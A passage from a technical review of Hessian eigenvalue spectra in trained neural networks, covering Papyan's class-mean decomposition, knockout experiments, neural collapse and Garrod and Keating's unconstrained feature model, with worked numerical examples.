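With four times as many dimensions as vectors, the bulk ends at 9 and the threshold for ℓ is 3. A special direction with variance ℓ = 2.5 therefore does not show up in the histogram, but if ℓ grows to 5, an outlier appears at 10. If the number of vectors instead rises to match the number of dimensions, the bulk ends at 4 and the threshold falls to 2, so ℓ = 2.5 is enough to produce an outlier, at 4.17.

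G is an average of outer products of this kind, with gradients as the vectors. But the theorem assumes independent entries, and the gradients of a real network are correlated. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) partly addresses this difficulty for a theoretical model trained by gradient descent, where the parameters depend on the same data that enter the Hessian. The bulk still has the form it would have for random data, and the spectrum changes only when outliers emerge from the bulk. The paper predicts that this emergence drives the learning of the harder features after the network has learned the easy ones.

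### Later training, learning rate and sample size

The outliers can shrink relative to the bulk after they have emerged and grown. Papyan tracked VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and measured the size of G relative to the edge of E's bulk. This ratio rose to a peak when the training error stopped dropping quickly and began its slow decline, then fell until G was negligible beside E. Under cross-entropy, growing confidence shrinks both G and E, so it does not by itself explain why G fell further. Because the ratio fell late in training, a spectrum from the last epoch may understate how prominent the outliers were while the network was learning most.

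Ghorbani and colleagues compared the ResNet-32's Hessian spectrum just before and just after a cut in the learning rate at step 40,000. The large eigenvalues shrank substantially, the density fell everywhere except in a tiny interval around zero, and the change lasted. These results contradict a common hypothesis that smaller steps let the optimiser settle into sharper minima, which would mean larger eigenvalues.

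That result has limits. A cut in the learning rate usually also lowers the training loss, and under cross-entropy the network's greater confidence in its predictions shrinks the curvature by itself. Meterez and colleagues saw curvature grow again in their language model as the learning rate decayed smoothly towards the end of training. Whether curvature rises or falls as the learning rate drops therefore seems to depend on the schedule and on how far the network has fitted its data.

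Removing the ResNet-32's residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also moved all the Hessian eigenvalues towards zero. This surprised Ghorbani and colleagues, because the loss surface had looked smoother with these connections in well-known two-dimensional plots.

The logarithmic spectrum of G shows the effect of sample size most clearly. Papyan varied the training set from 10 to 5,000 examples per class. The mini-bulk and the main bulk moved apart with more epochs and closer together with more examples. The distance between the main bulk and the K largest eigenvalues hardly changed in either case. In his general schematic the mini-bulk lies above the main bulk of G, but for a VGG11 trained on 136 images per class it lay below, so a mini-bulk can exist without showing up as a second set of outliers.

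*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) compares Hessian spectra for a 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, trained on 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent of a large text collection. With less data, the top eigenvalue was larger and more of the spectrum lay below zero.

### Batch normalisation

Some networks in these experiments had far more distant outliers than others, and Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation made the difference. They added it to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it. To compare the results they used the ratio

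```
ζ = λ₁ / λ_K
```

of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th largest, which does not change if one rescales the whole spectrum. Without batch normalisation, ζ was much larger throughout the training of the ResNet-32. Spectra of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet showed the same contrast.

Yet Papyan's VGG11 contained batch normalisation and still had about K outliers. The choice of ζ, as well as the difference between training and test mode, may explain part of this disagreement. Suppose K = 10 and the spectrum has one eigenvalue at 100, nine at 10 and a bulk that ends at 1. Then ζ = 10. If the largest eigenvalue falls to 10, ζ falls to 1, even though all ten outliers still lie far above the bulk. A spectrum can therefore have a low ζ and still have outliers, as long as none is much larger than the others.

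The largest outlier plausibly comes from the mean of the features. In 2020 Papyan attributed this outlier to the global mean, the average over all examples of all classes. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean, so it should shrink this outlier first and leave the other K − 1 outliers largely unchanged.

How much it shrinks depends on the ReLU that usually follows. For a unit whose input has mean 1 and variance 1, the squared mean of the ReLU's output is 61 per cent of its average square. Centring the input at zero, with the same variance, lowers this share to 32 per cent. The ReLU never returns negative numbers, so it creates a new mean, which may be why Papyan still found a separate top outlier in networks with batch normalisation.

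A further experiment shows that removing the mean does not fully explain why batch normalisation suppresses the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues trained one ResNet-32 with means and variances from each mini-batch, and another with those from the full dataset. The second network subtracts the global mean at least as accurately as the first, so its outliers should also have been weak if removing the mean were enough. Instead they were strong, and the network trained much more slowly. Something about computing the statistics afresh on each mini-batch must therefore contribute to the suppression.

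The largest eigenvalue was roughly the same in both networks throughout training, but its distance from the other eigenvalues differed between the fast network and the slow one. The comparison is therefore also useful for separating the top eigenvalue's size from its distance to the others.

### The Hessian of a single layer

Theorists often start from the Hessian of one layer, which is smaller and easier to analyse than the full matrix. Arjevani counts *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) among the works that found a similar structure layer by layer. In Arjevani's own regression networks, the layer-wise Hessians have repeated eigenvalues, as the full Hessian does.

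Papyan (2020) trained a plain network of eight fully connected layers, with 2,048 units in each hidden layer, and computed the spectrum of each layer's part of G. These are also the spectra of the layer-wise Hessian, because E vanishes within a layer of a ReLU network and batch normalisation in test mode only applies a fixed rescaling and shift. On MNIST, the last layer's spectrum had the full pattern of K outliers, a mini-bulk of about K² eigenvalues and a narrow main bulk around zero.

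The pattern is weaker in layers nearer the input. The gradient for a layer combines the features that enter it with the errors that come back from the output, and Papyan measured both. For one of his datasets, K outliers separated from the bulk at around the fourth or fifth layer for the features, and at around the fifth or sixth for the errors. In the first layers, the differences between classes were too small to produce outliers in either. K outliers in the whole network's Hessian can therefore come mostly from its later layers.

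The Hessians of individual layers do not determine the Hessian of the whole network. Granziol and Juarev tested approximations that keep only blocks along the diagonal of the Hessian, as many practical optimisation methods do. In medium-sized language models the error was about as large as the Hessian itself, and the approximation often pointed in the wrong direction. For ReLU networks the omitted blocks also contain all of E, which is the only source of negative curvature. A theorem about single layers can explain outliers in those layers, but it does not show how they combine.

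### Transformers and language models

In a language model, each token is a class, so the number of classes K is in the thousands or tens of thousands, and some classes occur far more often than others. None of the measurements described here shows K separate outliers in such a model.

The nearest result is from Meterez and colleagues, who plotted the eigenvalues of a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens in order of size. After training with batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the curve had a break at a rank of about 8,192. The eigenvectors before the break lay largely in the unembedding layer, the last matrix, which turns features into one score per token. The eigenvectors after it were spread across all kinds of layers, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. Meterez and colleagues connect the break with neural collapse.

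At a batch size of 1,024 the break disappeared. The proposed explanation is that Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its past gradients, which cancels the curvature of the unembedding layer almost completely when batches are large but only partly when they are small. This explanation concerns the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, whereas Papyan and Sagun et al. studied the Hessian without rescaling.

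A break at rank K is weaker evidence than K visible spikes. The measurement returned 1,200 Ritz values, too few to resolve 8,192 eigenvalues individually. Meterez and colleagues also used only one vocabulary size. Repeating the measurement with 4,096 and 16,384 tokens would show whether the break moves with K, as the outliers did in the Gaussian experiments.

Neural collapse in its usual form is also impossible in this model. A simplex frame for 8,192 classes needs 8,191 dimensions, and the features have 1,024. There is a simpler way to get nearly the same count. For the unembedding layer, G is the average of S ⊗ hhᵀ, where h is the feature vector. If all the feature vectors share a large common part m, then G contains the term

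```
(average of S) ⊗ mmᵀ
```

The second factor has one nonzero eigenvalue and the first has at most K − 1, so this term alone can produce 8,191 large eigenvalues, even if features do not cluster by class. The break at 8,192 is therefore compatible with neural collapse but does not establish it.

Unequal token frequencies make the outliers even harder to count. The diagonal entry of the averaged S for one token is the average of p(1 − p), which cannot exceed the token's average probability. A token that is a thousand times rarer than another therefore has an upper bound a thousand times lower, so the K eigenvalues should form a long slope instead of a cluster with a clear lower edge. Consistent with this, Meterez and colleagues describe the spectrum as resembling a power law both before and after the break.

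*Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) reports that Tang and others found a single power law in the large eigenvalues of both convolutional networks and language models, with the k-th eigenvalue falling as k to the power −s. A pure power law has no distinct gap between outliers and bulk. With s = 1, for example, neighbouring eigenvalues near rank 8,192 differ by about 0.01 per cent. If the power law holds all the way up the spectrum, the number of outliers in a language model is not well defined.

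The most extreme eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues found seem to have a different cause. At a batch size of 1,024, the rescaled Hessian had huge positive and negative outliers, and the negative ones were larger. The eigenvectors of all these outliers lay entirely in the matrices that carry features into the transformer's feed-forward layers. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the outliers come from units that are almost never active, whose past gradients are so close to zero that Adam's division hugely inflates their curvature.

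## Papyan's account: class means and cross-class means of gradients

The outliers in a trained network's Hessian come from G, but this alone does not explain why there are about K of them. Earlier work had treated G as a covariance of gradients. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, pointed out that G is a second moment, the average of each gradient's outer product with itself, without first subtracting the mean gradient.

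For the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the two matrices are

```
second moment = | 9  0 |        covariance = | 0  0 |
                | 0  1 |                     | 0  1 |
```

The mean of the two vectors is (3, 0). It adds an eigenvalue of 9, its squared length, to the second moment and nothing to the covariance. For any set of vectors with mean m, the second moment equals mmᵀ plus the covariance.

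A mean can produce an outlier even if it is short compared with the individual vectors. Suppose the vectors have 1,000 dimensions and scatter with variance 1 in every direction around a mean of length 5. A typical deviation from the mean has length about 32, so the mean is hard to notice in any single vector. But with enough vectors, the second moment has one eigenvalue at 26 and 999 at 1, because the scatter is spread over 1,000 directions and the mean lies along only one. If the vectors fall into K groups with different means, the second moment can have K such eigenvalues. Papyan claims that G has this structure and that the groups are the classes.

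### Extended gradients

The gradient of the loss on one example is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the label. G cannot be an average of outer products of these gradients alone, because when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 − α, those outer products shrink like α² as α falls, while G shrinks only like α.

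The missing contributions come from labels that the example does not have. An extended gradient is the gradient an example would produce if it carried another class's label. For example i of class c under the label k, it is

```
g_ick = Jᵀ (p − y_k)
```

where y_k has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. For k = c this is the ordinary gradient. Each example therefore has K extended gradients, and the whole training set has K²n.

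Getting from here to G takes one line of algebra. For a single example, multiply out the outer products of p − y_k and weight them by the probabilities:

```
Σ_k p_k (p − y_k)(p − y_k)ᵀ  =  ppᵀ − ppᵀ − ppᵀ + diag(p)  =  diag(p) − ppᵀ  =  S
```

This holds because the probabilities sum to 1 and the weighted sum of the y_k is p itself. Multiplying by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right and averaging over the examples gives the formula that Papyan uses in 2020:

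```
G = Σ w_ick g_ick g_ickᵀ        with  w_ick = p_k / (Kn)
```

The sum runs over all examples, classes and labels, and p_k is the probability the network assigns to label k on a given example. One would get the same matrix by drawing a random label for each example from the network's predicted probabilities, computing the gradient for that label, and averaging the outer products over many draws.

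The K biases of the last layer, the constants that a network adds to its outputs, show how much each label contributes. For them J is the identity matrix, so the extended gradient is just p − y_k. Take three classes and an example of class 1 with p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05):

| Label k | Weight p_k | p − y_k | Squared length | Weight × squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.90 | (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.015 | 0.0135 |
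| 2 | 0.05 | (0.90, −0.95, 0.05) | 1.715 | 0.0858 |
| 3 | 0.05 | (0.90, 0.05, −0.95) | 1.715 | 0.0858 |

The wrong labels have 10 per cent of the weight but contribute 93 per cent of the total. G in a trained classifier therefore comes mostly from the loss gradients for labels to which the network assigns low probability.

Calling G uncentred needs some care. With the weights above, each example's extended gradients average exactly to zero, because p − p = 0, so subtracting their overall mean would not change G. In 2019 Papyan instead multiplied each extended gradient by √p_k and took plain averages, which are not zero, but G is the same matrix either way. The outliers depend on the means of certain groups lying far from zero compared with the scatter inside each group. In the journal version of the 2020 paper, Papyan describes the earlier finding in these terms, attributing the outliers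 to the subspace that the class means span, whereas in his preprint he refers to unsubtracted means.

### Splitting G by class and by label

The extended gradients fall naturally into K² groups, one for each pair of a true class c and an assigned label k. Averaging within a group gives a cross-class mean g_ck. Averaging these again over the wrong labels of one class gives a class mean g_c:

```
w_ck = Σ_i w_ick             g_ck = Σ_i w_ick g_ick / w_ck
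w_c  = Σ_{k≠c} w_ck          g_c  = Σ_{k≠c} w_ck g_ck / w_c
```

Now apply the rule that a second moment equals the outer product of the mean plus a covariance. Applied to each of the K² groups, it separates the scatter of individual examples from the cross-class means. Applied again to the cross-class means of each class, it separates their scatter from the class mean. The result is

```
G = G_class + G_cross + G_within + G_same

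G_class  = Σ_c  w_c  g_c g_cᵀ
G_cross  = Σ_c Σ_{k≠c}  w_ck (g_ck − g_c)(g_ck − g_c)ᵀ
G_within = Σ_{i,c,k}  w_ick (g_ick − g_ck)(g_ick − g_ck)ᵀ
G_same   = Σ_c  w_cc g_cc g_ccᵀ
```

Papyan notes that the analysis of variance uses the same decomposition. G_class measures how far each class's average extended gradient lies from zero. G_cross measures how much that average changes with the wrong label, and G_within measures how much individual examples differ once the class and the label are fixed.

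In the three-class example, the average over the two wrong labels is (0.9, −0.45, −0.45). Its squared length is 1.215, and multiplying by the weight 0.1 gives 0.1215 for the class part. The two wrong labels deviate from this average by (0, −0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, −0.5), which gives 0.05 for the cross-class part. The correct label contributes 0.0135. The three contributions add up to 0.185, the total of the table's last column. G_within is zero because there is only one example.

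Papyan sets G_same aside because the gradients for the correct labels average to nearly zero at the end of training. Each example's weighted extended gradients also sum to zero, so w_cc g_cc = −w_c g_c, and the correct-label mean of every class points exactly opposite to its class mean. G_same therefore adds no new directions to G and only lengthens the class part by the ratio w_c/w_cc, which is 1/9 in the example and about 1/99 once the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99.

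The formulas also limit how many nonzero eigenvalues each part can have. G_class is a sum of K outer products, so it has at most K. For each class, G_cross contains K − 1 deviations whose weighted sum is zero, so it has at most K(K − 2), or 80 for ten classes. G_within has no comparably small limit because its number of nonzero eigenvalues can grow with the number of examples. Later work has adopted Papyan's estimate of about K² outliers in G. *DOME* (2025), a method that filters sharp directions out of stochastic gradients, starts from this estimate and from his finding that K of the outliers are much larger than the others.

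### Predicting outliers from averages

These limits alone are not enough to attribute the outliers to G_class, because its K eigenvalues could be tiny. So in 2019 Papyan compared their sizes directly. He trained the image classifiers VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 training-set sizes and 100 learning rates for each combination, for a total of 18,000 training runs.

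The eigenvalues of G_class take little computation to find. If the columns of a matrix A are the K class means, suitably scaled, then G_class = AAᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the K × K matrix AᵀA. For a VGG11 with ten classes, a 10 × 10 matrix of dot products replaces one with 28 million rows. The K largest eigenvalues of G were close to the predictions from AᵀA across datasets and sample sizes.

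The measured outliers were always at least as large as predicted, but this is not evidence for the theory, because the other parts of G have no negative eigenvalues and adding them cannot lower any of the ordered eigenvalues. Random matrix theory also predicts a gap between the measured and predicted values. In the example with the Baik, Ben Arous and Péché formula, a direction with variance 5 produced an outlier at 10. Papyan says this kind of effect probably explains the gap, but he did not calculate the size of the effect.

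He also plotted the K² cross-class means with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay close. In the trained networks, the points for each true class gathered around their class mean. On ImageNet, the points clustered by the assigned label k early in training, then switched to clustering by true class around epoch 10 for a VGG16 and around epoch 18 for a ResNet50, out of 350 epochs. These plots are weaker evidence than the eigenvalues, because t-SNE does not preserve distances and can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

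The last layer suggests why the arrangement switches. Its extended gradient is (p − y_k) ⊗ h, where h is the feature vector, so the cosine between two extended gradients is the cosine between their errors times the cosine between their features. At the start, p is nearly uniform and the features of different classes are similar. Two extended gradients with the same label k then point the same way, whatever their true classes, while two with different labels have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). Later, p is close to y_c, and the error is roughly y_c − y_k. Two such errors have a cosine of ½ if they share only the true class or only the assigned label. But features are now nearly identical within a class and nearly orthogonal between classes, so only the extended gradients that share a true class stay close together.

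### Knockout experiments

In 2020 Papyan tested every part of the split with what he calls knockouts. He removes one matrix from another and looks for features of the spectrum that disappear. A subtraction knockout replaces A with A − B. A projection knockout deletes from A every direction that B spans:

```
(I − BB⁺) A (I − BB⁺)
```

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, and BB⁺ projects onto the space that the columns of B span. If A is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and B is diagonal with entries 9 and 0, subtraction leaves the eigenvalues 1 and 1, while projection leaves 0 and 1. Subtraction removes only what B contributes. Projection also removes the ordinary scatter that happens to lie in the same direction.

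In his first knockouts, on a VGG11 trained on 5,000 MNIST images per class, Papyan traced the outliers to G in both the training and the test Hessian. Removing E left the outliers in place but shrank the bulk substantially.

In 2019 a plain histogram of G had revealed only the effect of G_class. In the logarithmic spectrum, for a VGG11 trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class, each of the three groups disappears with a different part:

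| Matrix removed from G | What disappears from the spectrum |
|---|---|
| G_class | the K outliers to the right of the main bulk |
| G_cross | the mini-bulk, which here lies to the left of the main bulk |
| G_within | the main bulk |
| G_same | nothing visible |

The knockout supports the claim that cross-class means form a distinct group of eigenvalues, but not the claim that this group always lies between the main bulk and the K largest eigenvalues, because of the mini-bulk's position in this network.

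Papyan then tracked the groups through training and across sample sizes. He plotted the logarithmic spectrum of G together with the eigenvalues of G_class + G_cross + G_same, which he calculated separately. The K largest of these eigenvalues lined up with the outliers of G, and the next K² − 2K lined up with the mini-bulk. The average eigenvalue of G_within, calculated for each class, marked the position of the main bulk. The match persisted as the groups shifted with more epochs and more examples. This is stronger evidence than a disappearing peak because it shows that the predictions also have the right size.

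The nearly constant distance between the main bulk and the K outliers as n grows is slightly puzzling. With a fixed network, averaging over more examples would spread the scatter in G_within over more directions, and its average nonzero eigenvalue would fall roughly as 1/n. The main bulk should then move further below the K outliers. But Papyan trained a new network for each sample size, so the total scatter within classes, relative to the class means, must have grown with n by enough to offset this effect. This is plausible, since a network can more easily make ten images of a class look alike than 5,000.

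### What a knockout can establish

Papyan writes that each of these matrices "causes" its feature of the spectrum. For the K outliers, this is a fair description of the algebra. He computed G_class from the labels and gradients, without using the eigenvectors of G, so subtracting it was not guaranteed to remove the outliers. Projecting out the class means is less informative about the size of the outliers, because deleting any K directions close to the top eigenvectors removes the top eigenvalues. It shows only that the class means lie close to those eigenvectors.

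However, the eigenvalues of a sum of matrices are not generally the sums of their eigenvalues, which can make attribution ambiguous. Suppose two matrices each have a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, along directions 45 degrees apart. Their sum has eigenvalues 1.71 and 0.29. Removing either matrix eliminates the large eigenvalue, so in a knockout test, either one would appear responsible for it. The test is unambiguous only if the parts occupy nearly orthogonal directions.

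A useful control would be to divide the examples into random groups instead of classes, subtract the group means in the same way, and measure the outliers again. If the outliers shrank as much as before, the effect would not be specific to the true classes.

The larger limitation is that a knockout changes a matrix but not the network. It can show that the outliers depend on large class means, but not why training makes those means large or what the spectrum would look like if training had produced different features. Answering those questions requires a theory of the features or experiments that change the training.

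A spectrum without outliers is just as hard to interpret. If the class means are too small relative to the scatter, or if there are more classes than feature dimensions, the spectrum may have no separate outliers even though the means exist. Papyan therefore advises researchers to measure the class means and the scatter directly instead of relying on eigenvalues.

### Features multiplied by errors

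The gradient for one layer is δ ⊗ h, and extended gradients differ only in having a separate error δ for each label k. Papyan proposes that the means factor in the same way:

```
g_c  ≈ δ_c  ⊗ h_c
g_ck ≈ δ_ck ⊗ h_c
```

Here h_c is the mean feature vector of class c, and δ_c and δ_ck are the corresponding means of the errors. Computing these products for each layer and concatenating them gives one vector for the whole network.

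This is an approximation because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages. If two examples have features 1 and 3 and errors 2 and 4, the average product is 7, but the product of the averages is 6. The difference of 1 is the covariance between features and errors. This covariance is zero if all examples in a class have the same features, which is the first condition of neural collapse.

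The factorisation explains how the outliers depend on the layer. The squared length of δ_c ⊗ h_c is the squared length of δ_c times that of h_c, so if the class means of the features double and those of the errors triple, their contribution to G grows 36-fold. Cosines multiply too. If the feature means of two classes have a cosine of 0.5 and their error means 0.4, their gradient means have a cosine of 0.2. The gradient means can therefore become nearly orthogonal, and give K distinct outliers, before either the feature means or the error means do.

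Papyan measured both factors in the eight-layer perceptron, where class means separate from the scatter only in the deeper layers. He removed the class means of the features with projection knockouts and compared the 750 largest eigenvalues before and after. The K outliers shrank towards the bulk, and the other eigenvalues barely changed.

Papyan then set aside the largest eigenvalue of the class-mean matrix, which comes from the global mean, and looked at how much the other K − 1 eigenvalues differed. Their spread is a way of measuring the angles between class means. For example, the sum of the outer products of two unit vectors with cosine ρ has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, whose ratio is 9 when ρ = 0.8 and 1.2 when ρ = 0.1. Papyan found that the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the smallest fell with depth, until the K − 1 eigenvalues were similar in size. He describes the class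 means as increasingly orthogonal after subtracting the global mean. In the exact limit, they form a simplex frame, with K − 1 equal eigenvalues.

The errors showed the opposite trend, with class means that were closest to orthogonal at the last layer. As the errors were propagated back towards the input, their class means became less orthogonal and shrank relative to the scatter. On one dataset, the K class-mean outliers of the errors had emerged by the fifth layer, but the first of the smaller cross-class outliers were clear only by the seventh. A mini-bulk in the Hessian therefore seems to depend more on the last few layers than the K large outliers do.

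The weight matrices have a related structure. At a minimum of a loss with weight decay, the average gradient of the data term exactly balances the pull of the decay, so

```
W = −(1/η) × average of  δ hᵀ
```

where η is the decay coefficient and δ is the error for the correct label. Replacing δ and h with their class means gives a matrix with at most K nonzero singular values, the counterpart of eigenvalues for matrices that need not be symmetric. When Papyan removed it from W, the K largest singular values largely merged with the rest in the deeper layers. The averages involved are tiny, but with his η of 5 × 10⁻⁴ the formula multiplies them by 2,000. Gradient means that are negligible in G can therefore still shape the weights.

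The factorisation also revealed an error in KFAC, a method that James Martens and Roger Grosse proposed in 2015 for approximating G to choose better training steps. For each layer, KFAC averages hhᵀ and δδᵀ separately over all classes and takes the Kronecker product of the two averages. This pairs the feature mean of every class with the error mean of every other class, so K large directions in each factor produce K² large products, although G has only K. In the perceptron, KFAC's outliers and mini-bulk were far from those of G. Papyan's correction, CFAC, forms a separate Kronecker product for each class and then averages the products. On CIFAR-10, its spectrum matched that of G almost perfectly in the last two layers, but in the second layer it was as far off as KFAC's. He compared only spectra, not training speed. KFAC is practical because a Kronecker product can be inverted by inverting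 its two small factors, but CFAC's sum of K products cannot in general be inverted this way.

### A logistic-regression model with three levels

All the evidence so far comes from measurements. To show that the three groups can follow from class structure alone, Papyan calculated the spectrum of G for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. An example of class c is

```
x = t e_c + z
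```

where e_c is a vector of length 1 along axis c, and z is random noise with variance 1 in each of D dimensions. The signal strength is s = t². He assumes that the classifier gives every example a probability of 1 − α for the correct class and α/(K − 1) for each wrong one.

Under this assumption, the matrix S is the same for all examples of a class, and G is the average of S_c ⊗ xxᵀ. Averaged over the noise, xxᵀ becomes s e_c e_cᵀ + I, so

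```
expected G = (1/K) Σ_c  S_c ⊗ (s e_c e_cᵀ + I)
```

The eigenvalues of S_c are easy to find. It has the eigenvalue αK(1 − α)/(K − 1) along the direction that contrasts the correct class with the average of the wrong ones. It has α/(K − 1) along the K − 2 directions that contrast wrong classes with one another, and 0 along the direction that raises all outputs equally. The signal term keeps these eigenvalues separate for every class, multiplied by s/K. The noise term averages S_c over the classes, which gives the same value in every contrast direction. With b = 2 − αK/(K − 1), the complete spectrum is

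| Group | Number of eigenvalues | Eigenvalue | Value for K = 10, α = 0.1, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | K | α/(K − 1) × (s(1 − α) + b) | 1.02 |
| Mini-bulk | K(K − 2) | α/(K − 1) × (s/K + b) | 0.132 |
| Main bulk | (K − 1)(D − K) | α/(K − 1) × b | 0.021 |
| Zero | D | 0 | 0 |

For ten classes, there are 10 outliers, 80 eigenvalues in the mini-bulk and 9(D − 10) in the main bulk. The signal part of each outlier comes from G_class and G_same. With the numbers in the table, they contribute 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the 9-to-1 ratio that the zero-sum rule requires. The signal part of the mini-bulk, 0.111, comes from G_cross.

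The factor α/(K − 1) appears in every row, so the overall size of the spectrum mostly reflects the classifier's confidence. Halving α to 0.05 gives levels of 0.54, 0.066 and 0.011, about half the earlier values. The gaps between the levels depend mainly on the signal. With α = 0.1 and a weak signal of s = 4, the levels are 0.061, 0.025 and 0.021, so the mini-bulk would be hard to tell from the main bulk. As s grows, the ratio of the outliers to the mini-bulk approaches K(1 − α), or 9 in this example, so the outliers should usually be much easier to see than the mini-bulk.

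Papyan also treats the ratio of outliers to bulk as a predictor of misclassification, but the journal version restricts this claim to logistic regression on this kind of Gaussian data.

The model leaves out several features of real networks. The assumed probabilities do not depend on the noise in x, whereas the outputs of an actual linear classifier would vary between examples. They are also not learned, so α and s can vary independently, although a stronger signal would normally make the classifier more confident. The theorem describes the expected matrix, whose main bulk is a single value. With a limited number of examples, the bulk widens and can cover the mini-bulk. All K outliers are equal, so the model does not reproduce the single, much larger eigenvalue in Papyan's schematic. Still, the model has no hidden layers and learns no features, and the noise around each class mean never shrinks.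 Three levels can therefore appear without neural collapse, as long as the class means are large enough compared with the noise.

### The 2020 remark on neural collapse

Papyan's work on spectra describes two parts of neural collapse. With depth, class means grow relative to the scatter around them, and they approach equal lengths and angles. Papyan, Han and Donoho make the connection to the Hessian explicit in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, where they discuss it briefly in their review of related work. They write that the outliers could emerge only because the class means were larger than the standard deviation within classes. As the features of each class merge, that standard deviation becomes much smaller than the means, and the outliers separate from the bulk. They conclude that the merging of features and the convergence of the class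 means to a simplex frame together explain the observed spectra.

They give no derivation, and Garrod and Keating criticise the remark for this. The derivation is short for the last layer, where the extended gradient is (p − y_k) ⊗ h and p depends only on h. If all examples of a class have the same feature vector, then for each label k they also have the same extended gradient. G_within is then zero in that layer, and at most K(K − 1) nonzero eigenvalues remain, all of which come from class means and cross-class means.

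The remark is less convincing as an explanation of when the outliers appear. Neural collapse develops mostly after a network classifies its training examples correctly, but Ghorbani and colleagues saw isolated eigenvalues early in training, so outliers can appear without complete collapse. The example with a mean of length 5 and deviations of length 32 shows why a modest class mean is enough if the scatter is spread over many directions.

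The argument also covers only part of the network. It works for the last layer and any other layer whose incoming features have collapsed, because everything the network computes from identical features is identical. It fails in earlier layers, where examples of the same class still have different features. Papyan, Han and Donoho measured collapse in the features entering the last layer, but the Hessian spectra they wanted to explain involve the parameters of every layer.

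## Garrod and Keating's account: collapsed features under squared loss

Garrod and Keating provide the derivation missing from Papyan, Han and Donoho's remark, for a simplified network whose last L layers all collapse. They give every eigenvalue and eigenvector of the Hessian for each of those layers.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Observations in Deep Learning*, originally proved this only for linear layers and relied on experiments for ReLU. All the outliers in their model had the same size, unlike Papyan's, and they suspected that either the linear layers or the free features were responsible. The May 2026 version, which has a new title, attributes the equal sizes to the squared loss, because the corresponding theorem for cross-entropy has outliers of several sizes. It also adds theorems for ReLU layers and for the Hessian of the whole network.

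### The deep unconstrained feature model

Cut a classifier in two. The first part, the feature map, turns each input into a list of d features. The second part, the head, has L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, and W_L produces the K outputs. The deep unconstrained feature model discards the feature map and treats the features of each training example as free variables, which gradient descent adjusts along with the weights. If the columns of H are these feature vectors and the columns of Y are the labels, the loss for a linear head is

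```
ℒ = ‖W_L … W₁ H − Y‖² / (2Kn)  +  ½λ ( ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² + ‖H‖² )
```

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the regularisation. In the ReLU version, a ReLU stands between each weight matrix and the next.

This formula depends on each input only through its label, so the model predicts the same spectrum for handwritten digits, photographs, and photographs with shuffled labels. The model therefore cannot explain why the spectra of two datasets differ.

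Garrod and Keating justify the model theoretically by arguing that a large enough network can approximate any function, so its feature map can send each training input to wherever the loss is lowest. At a global optimum, the network's features should therefore match the model's. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli's theorem on ResNets and transformers makes this correspondence rigorous for some architectures. But Garrod and Keating give more weight to the model's success in reproducing known facts about neural collapse and predicting new ones that experiments later confirmed, such as how the geometry changes when some classes have more examples than others. Súkeník and colleagues also reported in 2023 that trained networks produce features suited to deep collapse. Garrod and Keating apply the model only to very large networks at the end of training.

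The penalty on H is the least realistic part of the model. Ordinary weight decay acts on the parameters of the feature map, not on the features it outputs. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) list this mismatch among their concerns about such models.

### A layer's Hessian as a product of two factors

Take one layer of the linear head, with weight matrix W. Let h be the feature vector that enters it and let A be the product of all the later weight matrices, so that the output is z = AWh. If W changes by a small matrix D, the output changes by exactly ADh, because z is linear in W. The squared loss on this example then gains the second-order term

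```
½ ‖ADh‖²  =  ½ vec(D)ᵀ ( AᵀA ⊗ hhᵀ ) vec(D)
```

where vec(D) is D flattened row by row. In a linear head A is the same for every example, so averaging affects only the second factor:

```
layer-wise Hessian  =  AᵀA  ⊗  (average of hhᵀ)
```

This formula holds throughout training, even before the features collapse, and it accounts for one factor of K in K². The matrix A has K rows, one per output, so AᵀA has at most K nonzero eigenvalues in any classifier with K outputs. The other factor requires collapse, because the average of hhᵀ can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are features, and it has only K once each class's features have collapsed to their mean.

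### K² equal eigenvalues

Dang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with linear layers and at least K features, every global optimum of this loss shows collapse in all L layers, provided λ is below a threshold. Above the threshold, setting every weight to zero gives a lower loss than fitting the labels.

At such an optimum, let v₁, …, v_K be the directions of the class means that enter the layer, and u₁, …, u_K the directions of the class means that leave it. Each set forms an orthogonal frame. The average of hhᵀ therefore has K equal eigenvalues, with eigenvectors v_k. The rows of A point along the means that leave the layer, so AᵀA also has K equal eigenvalues, with eigenvectors u_c. Their Kronecker product is

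```
layer-wise Hessian  =  ρ × Σ_c Σ_k (u_c ⊗ v_k)(u_c ⊗ v_k)ᵀ
```

It has K² nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to ρ, and each eigenvector pairs a class mean of one layer with a class mean of the previous layer.

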